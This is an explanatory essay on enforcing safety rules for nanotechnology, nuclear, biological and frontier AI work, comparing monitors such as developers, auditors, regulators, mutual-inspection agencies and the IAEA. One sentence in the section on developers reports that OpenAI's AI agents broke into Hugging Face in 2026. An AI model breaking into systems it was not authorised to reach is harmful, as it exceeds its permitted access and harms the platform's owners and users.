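# Enforcing safety rules for dangerous technologies: who would monitor compliance, and would governments accept outside restraint?

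## From written guidelines to rules that can be enforced

Governments enforce most safety rules for technology at home by licensing laboratories, sending inspectors and prosecuting violators. National enforcement is not enough for a few technologies, because a single state, company or small group that ignored the rules could cause a catastrophe in countries that followed them. Nuclear and biological weapons are the established examples, and many researchers and officials now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Rules for these technologies have to cover everyone who could cause such a catastrophe. But no world authority has a general right to enter a country and look for violations, so enforcement depends heavily on what governments agree to allow.

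Nanotechnology researchers faced this problem before there was any machine to regulate. They were interested in molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making objects by putting molecules in place under programmed control. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who made the idea widely known in the 1980s, expected it to make goods cheap and abundant. It might also allow a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe the worst case, popularly called "gray goo", in which replicators that can survive outdoors turn living matter all over the world into more replicators.

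Nobody has built such a machine, or a molecular manufacturing system of any kind. The nanotechnology on sale today is different. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are very small structures, but they do not let anyone manufacture large objects according to a program, as the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy points out. People in the field also came to worry less about an accident. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the law professor Glenn Reynolds (2003) judged a runaway replicator virtually impossible to produce by mistake and quite difficult to produce on purpose. He worried about deliberate abuse, which good laboratory practice does not prevent.

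### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that Drexler had helped to found, and its sister body, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a three-day workshop in Monterey. The participants, who included Drexler and Reynolds, drafted guidelines for developing nanotechnology safely, modelled on the voluntary rules for gene research. They hoped that organisations funding nanotechnology would adopt them. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that humanity might have to give up some lines of research. The institute invited him to its next discussion, where he proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 of the guidelines, which the institute put on the web that June for open review, included discounts on premiums for organisations that certified their compliance.

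Many of the early rules concerned machine design. Under these rules, a replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural environment. It should depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist outdoors, and its instructions should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles them. These features make accidents less likely, but a designer can choose to leave them out.

In Version 4, of October 2004, the Foresight Institute shifted the focus to conduct and recast the text as three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users rated their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5. A company would ask itself, for instance, whether its devices left an audit trail. The maximum score was 40 for professionals and companies and 55 for governments. The format came from quality-control programmes in industry, where a firm has its own reasons to want an honest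 answer. A firm hiding dangerous work has no such reason, and it could give itself 40. But under one item on the government card, developers would gain access to advanced forms of the technology only if they admitted third-party inspectors, who would have to protect trade secrets.

The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes an older idea from the same circle for reducing the motive to cheat. Regulators would separate experimental devices from approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose factories could make it cheaply for everyone, so people who only wanted the product would have no need to break the safety rules.

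In the sixth draft of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, released in April 2006, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that the text would eventually have to become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework. It might then be enforced through laboratory certification, random open inspections, professional standards and peer pressure, insurance requirements, stiff legal and economic penalties, and other sanctions. He conceded that enforcement would be "inherently imperfect", but wrote that unpredictable inspections with swift and predictable consequences might still deter better than the alternatives. He also admitted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. The group endorsed no treaty, which left open who would inspect a laboratory in a country that had refused. Reynolds, who thought well of the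 Guidelines, described them more as guidance for writing regulations than as regulations.

The group was reluctant about treaties partly because of a numerical argument. Jacobstein wrote that a 100% effective ban could in theory remove the danger, but a 99.99% effective ban could leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01% who evaded it. The 2000 version was firmer, saying that the 99.99% effective ban "would" have this result. Reynolds made the same argument with 99.999%, and added that a rogue state that evaded the ban would have a monopoly, while the countries that obeyed it would have no countermeasure.

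The figures are illustrative, and the argument that a nearly complete ban may be worse than none also depends on three assumptions: the evaders can finish the work with the few people and tools left to them, one success is enough to do great harm, and law-abiding countries cannot defend themselves without the forbidden technology. If harm instead rises with the number of weapons or of countries that hold them, stopping most of the effort is worth a great deal. Jacobstein counted the control of nuclear weapons as a partial success of this kind, but he said the treaty against biological weapons was massively violated almost from the day it was signed.

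A voluntary code would miss far more than 0.01% of developers. The argument for the Guidelines is that they let responsible developers keep the technology, so they can build monitoring systems and countermeasures against everyone else. Not everyone accepted this. In an essay in the Foresight Institute's archives, Mark Gubrud feared that new and secret arsenals would shorten warning times and upset the balance of power until large-scale rearmament and war became likely. He instead favoured international regimes that combined arms control, verification and limits on military capabilities.

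### Drexler's case against a worldwide ban

Scepticism about treaties predates the Guidelines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler considered the ways of stopping research in nanotechnology and AI and rejected each. A ban in one country or alliance would give the lead to someone else, possibly a more repressive state. He found a verifiable worldwide ban more promising and allowed that a similar strategy might have a chance with nuclear weapons, but he thought it would fail for nanotechnology and AI, for two reasons.

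One reason was the lack of any natural place to stop. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so governments would have to give up something useful and close at hand wherever they stopped. Reynolds later showed the problem this would create for legislators. A narrow ban, such as one on building molecular assemblers (devices that would put molecules in place), would exempt a great deal of research that people could readily turn into assemblers, and the last stage would continue in secret. A ban broad enough to cover that research would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology.

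The other reason was concealment. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, so inspectors can at least limit the size of a secret force, but dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software is intangible. Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that some laboratory, or eventually some hacker in a basement, was not on the verge of a breakthrough. According to Reynolds, the main tools of nanotechnology research in 2003 were computers and two kinds of microscope that can image and move single atoms, both inexpensive and often homemade. Recognisable equipment would appear once the field matured, but he thought a ban would be too late by then.

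Drexler also concluded that adequate checking would require each side's experts to have constant access to the other side's laboratories, "a relationship as close as the most thorough cooperation imaginable". He had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, but rivals who distrust each other enough to need a ban would be the least likely to grant such access. He considered joint development, which would demand no more openness than verification, but doubted that it would make anyone safe. He observed that two gunmen with weapons drawn on each other are evenly matched, but the one who shoots first still wins. He proposed instead an "active shield", an automated defence designed to stop dangerous devices without threatening anyone else.

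### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons seem to have both features that Drexler found missing. A bomb needs particular isotopes of rare metals, so negotiators can set limits on the material and inspectors can count it. Nuclear programmes also need large, conspicuous plants and, until recently, needed specialised equipment that exporting countries could control. Molecular manufacturing, by contrast, might use carbon, which is available everywhere.

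Even so, North Korea, India and Pakistan all developed nuclear weapons, as Reynolds acknowledged. The scarcity of material slowed their work and made it easier to notice, but did not prevent it. The line between civilian and military nuclear work is also less natural than Drexler's account suggests, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore left enrichment legal and relied on inspection to confirm its peaceful use. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the arms control specialist Edward Ifft describes how a country can exploit this loophole by building up a lawful civilian programme, withdrawing from the treaty and then making weapons quickly.

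This history weakens the first of Drexler's reasons more than the second. Negotiators can choose a somewhat arbitrary stopping point on a continuous path, but it only helps if inspectors can find evidence of which side a country is on. The prospects for enforcement therefore depend on physical facts about each technology, and these can change. Drexler treated AI as the intangible case, yet training the largest AI systems now takes thousands of advanced chips, and Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the data centres and their power sources are visible infrastructure. But the finished model is still software that people can copy.

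### Sovereignty, dual use and verification

Being able to see a plant is of limited use to outside inspectors if they cannot enter it, and they need the state's consent to enter because of sovereignty, a state's claim to final authority on its territory. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, explains that a verification system cannot legally verify compliance by states that have chosen to stay outside the treaty. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear bombs. States that do join usually bargain on the basis of reciprocity. Each wants to inspect the others as closely as possible, but can expect to do so only if it accepts equally close inspection itself. The UN General Assembly set a further limit in 1978,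 when it called for verification methods that do not "unduly interfere with the internal affairs of other States".

A second complication is that many technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. Ifft remarks that every country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make biological weapons, so a report that a country has this capability is less alarming than it sounds. Jacobstein raised the same difficulty as an objection to simply adding molecular manufacturing to the existing weapons treaties. He considered it more like chemical technology than chemical weapons, and thought that treaties might properly cover particular military applications but not the whole field. An inspector who finds dual-use equipment therefore learns little, because the purpose or the quantity matters and both are harder to see.

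Discussions of these problems often confuse three terms. Monitoring is collecting information about whether a party is keeping a rule. Verification is monitoring plus using that information to judge whether the party complies. Ifft places this judgement at the political level. Under the bilateral American treaties with Moscow, an inspection team could identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because governments hold other evidence the team has not seen. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in resolving disputes under three of these treaties often depended on political rather than technical considerations.

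Enforcement is broader than either, because it includes everything that makes breaking a rule unattractive or impossible, including the response to a breach. Verification contributes by deterring violations, even when it is imperfect, because violators can't be sure whether they will escape notice or for how long. That supports Jacobstein's hopes for random inspection. But deterrence works only on parties that care about getting caught, and UNIDIR warns that no verification system can substitute for credible enforcement measures.

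### The five parts of a regime

Holding states to a safety rule requires five parts: the rule itself, a monitor, access for the monitor, a way to detect violations, and a response to them. The Foresight Guidelines contained a draft of the rule and listed ideas for some of the other parts.

Without a clear rule, nobody can establish that a breach has occurred. Ifft attributes many compliance disputes to differing interpretations of treaty language, changes in technology or new developments. A treaty's wording also determines what inspectors may investigate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, so even clear evidence that a country was preparing a test would not be a legitimate reason to request an on-site inspection.

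Without a monitor, the parties to a rule assess themselves, as they did with the Foresight scorecards, or depend on whichever states have the best intelligence services. Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia could reach an informed view of technical activities in Iran. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, still has no permanent international verification system.

A monitor also needs access to people, records and sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) operates safeguards, the accounting and inspection system used to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. After North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002, the agency could no longer verify that the country was not diverting material to weapons. Losing access at least serves as a warning. Access that is too narrow can do more harm, because a cheating state may cite the inspections it has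 passed as proof that it is complying.

Under UNIDIR's standard, monitoring must reveal a breach while the other parties still have time to respond, and ideally they would see warning signs before it happens. The time needed varies with the technology. Daley writes that a monitor who discovers a forbidden AI training run only after someone has trained and copied the model has provided "information, not a warning". There might be even less time to respond to a replicator that can spread outdoors.

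The last step is responding to violations. In 2003 the IAEA's governing board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. A competent monitor had applied an existing rule, and its finding had reached the Security Council, which has the authority to act on threats to peace. But when Ifft wrote about the case two years later, neither the Council nor the Assembly had taken any action. North Korea exploded its first nuclear device in October 2006.

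## Who could do the monitoring

Besides the IAEA, governments rely on companies to monitor themselves, on private auditors and suppliers, on their own regulators, on inspectors from neighbouring countries and on people who leak information. How useful a monitor is depends on what it can see, who pays and appoints it, and what it can do when it finds something wrong. People close to the work see most of it but often have the strongest reasons to keep quiet, while outsiders have fewer such reasons but usually need permission to look.

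### Developers themselves

A developer can see its own records and test results and can stop a dangerous project the same day, but it also bears the losses from stopping. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Months later, in July 2026, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The staff were better placed than any outsider to see the problem, but they could not make the company act.

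Self-monitoring has its best record in recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, worked out terms for resuming them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its 1976 guidelines on those terms. Researchers had to match each class of experiment with a level of containment, such as sealed cabinets or bacteria too weak to survive outdoors, and the guidelines banned a few experiments. A biosafety committee at each institution reviewed the work. Congress debated turning the rules into law but never did, and companies without NIH money generally followed them anyway. The experiments caused no known outbreak in the years that followed, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules.

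The guidelines were not entirely voluntary, because the NIH funded much of the field and could withdraw its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approval of his university's committee. The NIH did not learn of the experiments until they were over, but Cline then lost federal grants and his post as head of a division.

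The good safety record is also weak evidence about enforcement. The hazard turned out to be smaller than biologists had feared, so careless laboratories would probably have avoided disaster too. Most of the researchers were academics who wanted to publish and had little to gain from secret work. The guidelines did not stop Soviet military laboratories, which had much more to gain from secrecy, from applying genetic engineering to pathogens.

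Later voluntary schemes for nanotechnology had no comparable power over their members. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) reviewed eleven of them in the United States, the European Union and across borders. "Soft law" here means nonbinding norms and the techniques for implementing them. Many of the schemes involved only shallow commitments, few actively promoted implementation, and none did significant monitoring or gave strong incentives to comply. They dealt with present-day nanomaterials, which are far less dangerous than the replicators that worried Drexler, so their members had less reason to accept close scrutiny.

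Soft law can include checks on compliance. Abbott and colleagues mention the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which has third-party verification, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests and tracks their timber to market. Timber companies gain a label that customers recognise, but nobody offers laboratories a comparable reward for giving up a dangerous capability. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, accordingly treated professional self-regulation as a welcome first step that could buy time for governments to set up international agencies with power to verify and enforce.

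### Insurers, auditors and suppliers

Some private firms can act as gatekeepers because developers need something from them. Insurers have long done this. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered. An insurer pays for accidents, so it has a reason to inspect carefully, and it can raise the premium or refuse cover. This works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than its capital and has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that point. When American insurers would not cover the full cost of a severe reactor accident, Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Bill Joy's proposal for compulsory insurance would have the same problem with replicators, and a government building a weapon does not need insurance.

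Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an audit of an AI developer can mislead without anyone lying. The auditor accepts a narrow scope, tests only what falls inside it and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The auditor may also have helped to design the controls it is checking. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but the conflict of interest she describes is familiar from finance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, compares developers who fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

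Suppliers are more independent, since they can refuse a sale. A firm that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large firms do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. They pay for the screening themselves, so a competitor that skips it saves money and attracts the customers who most need checking. Screening can also miss dangerous orders. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

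At the end of 2025, no known law in any country required all DNA suppliers to screen their orders. In the United States, the Biden administration had announced, in a document archived by The American Presidency Project, that federal agencies would require recipients of their funding to buy only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, starting in 2025. This requirement would not have covered privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

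### The American AI accord of 2026

The leading American AI companies have promised to combine self-monitoring with private audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities ("frontier" AI means the most capable systems). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a committee of its board review the findings. The controls are meant to track what a model can do and keep it from hacking into other systems.

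Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball. Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list lets one company inspect another. Some of those steps were things the companies already did or had promised.

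The accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to set the scope of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he also sees unanswered questions. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called it a start, and the accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

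The case for going further rests mostly on competition. A company that delays a model after a bad audit bears the whole cost of the delay, while a rival that ignores a similar finding gets to market first. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in these "race dynamics" would reduce the risks. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. A legal duty would cover every competitor, including companies that did not sign the accord, and would still apply after a change of management.

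The main practical objection is that laws in this field quickly become outdated. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technological progress had already made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete. But a law could set only the things that change slowly, such as an auditor's qualifications, right of access and freedom to publish unfavorable findings, and leave the choice of tests to a regulator. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that governments can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

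### National regulators

Taxpayers or a levy on the industry usually fund regulators, who can demand documents and impose fines. On frontier AI, American states have moved ahead of Congress. Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, after California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. All three follow the same basic template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the deadlines in New York and California.

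The European Union's AI Act has similar rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, while the threshold in the California law is 10^26.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
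| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports | Publish a safety framework and model reports | The same, plus an annual audit | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
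| Outside check | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Independent auditor, hired by the developer | The Commission can evaluate a model and demand access |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European and state laws differ far more in their fines than in the duties they impose. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, while the fine for a first violation in any of the three states is at most $1 million. An American company might pay that to avoid a week's delay, although a public finding against it could also hurt its reputation and help people who sue it.

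The reporting deadlines matter less than they appear to. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have nothing to report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the earlier laws, including parts of the European one, generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

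The Illinois audit is meant to fix this. It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. A company that passes the threshold later gets 90 days, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

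This is stronger than the accord because the attorney general can go to court over it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also measures the developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so a developer with undemanding rules could pass by following them.

A federal regulator could choose the examiners itself. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and a government commission supervises. Companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations essay called the structure reasonable but raised concerns about the details. In 2026 outside evaluators had access to a model only if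 the company agreed, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered a single release. Most people able to test such models worked for the companies. A body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. The essay recommended using money from outside the industry to fund the writing of safety standards, and having the companies pay only for shared testing tools.

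National regulators have also had conflicting aims. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A government that sees an industry as vital to its power is tempted to put promotion ahead of safety, even when separate agencies handle them.

#### Why a rival would not believe them

Even an honest and well-funded regulator does little to reassure a rival country. Suppose two governments agreed to cap the size of AI training runs and each left the checking to its own agency. A government that kept the agreement would publish a clean report, but one that secretly broke it would almost certainly publish one too, since it controls the agency. The other government could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean report.

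Suppose, for illustration, that the rival initially sees a 20% chance that a government is cheating, and that 95% of cheating governments could still produce a clean report. A clean report from the government itself would lower the rival's estimate only to about 19%. If an independent inspector would catch half of all cheating governments, a clean report from that inspector would lower the estimate from 20% to about 11%.

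National laws also tend to leave out the activities that rival governments fear most. The European AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an American state has no authority to inspect a Pentagon laboratory. If a regulator finds something with military value, its government will probably classify the finding.

Having one country's regulator inspect the other's laboratories would create a conflict of interest. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, notes that a verifier with frontier laboratories at home could go easy on them or use inspections to spy on competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations essay predicted that even friendly governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

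### Neighbours and rivals

Argentina and Brazil dealt with their distrust by inspecting each other. Both had developed uranium enrichment outside full international safeguards, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The two governments share the costs and appoint equal numbers of members to the commission that runs the agency. Inspectors have a strong reason to be diligent, because overlooking a breach by the rival country would endanger their own.

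ABACC has no power to punish. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Two friendly neighbours might also agree to overlook each other's secrets, and other countries would have no way to know. To address this risk, a further agreement has the IAEA apply safeguards alongside ABACC. ABACC has also given the two countries some diplomatic protection. Neither had adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, by 2011, when the main group of nuclear exporters agreed to accept ABACC in its place for the time being.

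The history of Argentina and Brazil's joint nuclear inspection agency limits how far other countries can copy it. Before the agency existed, both countries had returned to civilian rule, and their presidents had toured each other's sensitive plants in 1987 and 1988. Mutual inspection therefore strengthened a relationship that was already improving. The two nuclear programmes were also roughly equal, so neither side had a large lead to protect. A country well ahead in AI would reveal more to foreign inspectors than its own inspectors would learn abroad.

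Rival states can also monitor each other without permission or help, using their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, known as national technical means. The monitoring government staffs and pays for the work and can act on the results as it likes. It can detect what is visible or audible from outside, such as a missile silo or a new power line, but much less of what happens inside buildings.

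Other countries have to take a government's word for what its intelligence agencies found, because showing the evidence may reveal how the government got it. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them. After the invasion, American investigators found neither. A state that has already decided on a confrontation is a poor judge of ambiguous intelligence, and its mistakes make later accurate warnings harder to believe.

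### International inspectorates

An international body can give many countries evidence that none of them controls. The IAEA does this for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical plants. Member states fund such a body, usually in shares that reflect their wealth, and its inspectors work for the organisation even when their own governments nominated them. Both agencies can report a problem to their member states, but they cannot force entry or impose sanctions, so they depend on governments for access and for any response.

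The network that monitors for nuclear tests needs less access. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up stations around the world that detect ground vibrations, sound waves in air and water, and radioactive particles. Australia hosts 21 of these facilities, the third most of any country. The treaty's organisation sends the data to member governments, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Stations in several countries usually detect an explosion large enough to matter, so members don't need to trust any particular host. This approach wouldn't work for AI training runs, because they don't send out signals that distant stations could detect.

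The Lowy Institute article proposes that states without frontier laboratories take the lead in AI verification. Australia, for example, would have no companies of its own to favour and no advanced programme that could use a rival's secrets. But it is a close American ally, so Beijing would be unlikely to regard it as neutral. The article presents it as a contributor to a multilateral body rather than a referee. Countries with no frontier AI industry also have fewer people who know how to inspect one, so an inspectorate would probably have to recruit from the industry it was watching, which could make it less independent.

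Industry can influence international bodies too. Hughes cites critics of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards programme, who complained that it consulted corporate representatives far more than public health advocates. Negotiators also tend to settle for weak rules because stronger ones take more time and resources to agree on.

### Whistleblowers and citizens

Insiders can reveal violations that official monitors have missed. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad laboratory, defected to Britain and described a Soviet biological weapons programme much larger than Western governments had realised. Satellite photographs of its buildings could not show what the scientists inside intended. The Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention since it entered into force in 1975.

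The physicist Joseph Rotblat wanted to make this kind of disclosure part of arms control. Under his idea of "societal verification", treaties would require countries to pass laws giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Anyone who knew of a violation could then act as a monitor, at almost no cost to the public, but informants would risk punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear programme in 1986, spent eighteen years in prison.

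American AI laws protect whistleblowers on a smaller scale. California lets covered employees sue an employer that retaliates against them and recover legal fees if they win, according to Wilson Sonsini. Illinois requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These protections help people who report on a company in a country with independent courts. They do little for someone who reports on a secret government project and may be prosecuted for revealing classified information, and even less for someone living under a dictatorship.

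Private groups sometimes monitor compliance from outside. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly identified a nuclear site at Natanz, and that December the Institute for Science and International Security, a research organisation in Washington, published commercial satellite pictures of it. The exiles had their own political aims, so the claim needed checking, and inspectors visited the site in February 2003. Inspectors can use such tips to decide where to look, but they cannot rely on receiving them, and the absence of a whistleblower is very weak evidence that a government is complying.

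### The candidates compared

| Monitor | What it can see | Who pays and appoints it | Its power | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own records, staff and tests | The developer | Can stop the work at once | Bears the cost of stopping, and may ignore its own staff |
| Insurer | What the customer discloses or lets it inspect | An insurance company, from premiums | Can raise prices or refuse cover | Has little stake in losses beyond its capital; governments need no policy |
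| Private auditor | What the contract or law allows | Usually the developer | Can issue a bad report | Narrow scope and dependence on the client |
| DNA supplier | Orders and customers | The supplier | Can refuse a sale | Disguised orders and competitors that do not screen |
| National regulator | Whatever domestic law opens to it | A government, sometimes through a levy | Fines and orders | National interest, military exemptions, no credibility with rivals |
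| Neighbouring state (ABACC) | Declared nuclear plants in the other country | Both governments equally | Can report a breach or end the agreement | Collusion, or a collapse in relations |
| Rival state's intelligence | What sensors and spies can reach | The watching state | Can use its own diplomatic, economic or military means | Hidden activity, secret evidence and political bias |
| International inspectorate | Sites and data that states have agreed to open | Member states | Can report to them | Refused access, weak mandates or no response |
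| Whistleblowers and citizens | Whatever they happen to know or can observe | Nobody, or private groups | Publicity and tips to officials | Retaliation, unreliable claims and patchy coverage |

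## How inspectors detect a breach

Violations of a rule on dual-use technology are often hard to detect because they look like ordinary work. The IAEA has the longest experience with this problem. It made its first field inspection in 1962 and applied safeguards in 190 countries in 2024. Its method resembles a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material and plants, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements.

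Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use. A government could break such an agreement by diverting declared material, secretly producing material at a declared plant, or running an undeclared plant. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't have to find a bomb or prove intent to build one.

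### The declaration and the first check

The government first reports all the nuclear material its agreement covers. Inspectors then visit the sites to count and measure what is there. Every later calculation starts from this inventory, so material the government leaves out will never show up as a loss.

The government must also describe each plant's design, including its layout and how material moves through it. For a new plant, it must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors use the design to choose where to take measurements and install equipment, and later compare the finished building with the drawings. They can repeat this check until the plant has closed and they have confirmed that nobody can use it again.

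From then on, the government reports each month's changes in its stocks within 30 days of the month's end. It also reports the result of each physical stocktaking.

### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot trace every gram of nuclear material in a large industry, so the IAEA has had to decide how large a loss it must be able to detect. It measures losses against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so a bomb can contain less, as the Nagasaki bomb did with about 6 kg of plutonium.

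The IAEA also has to decide how quickly it must find the loss. It starts from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals simplify this to one month, three months or a year.

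| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

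The detection-time goals are longer for low-enriched uranium because a state would have to enrich it further, and for irradiated fuel because a state would have to separate the plutonium or uranium from intensely radioactive waste. Both tasks take time and create more signs for inspectors to notice.

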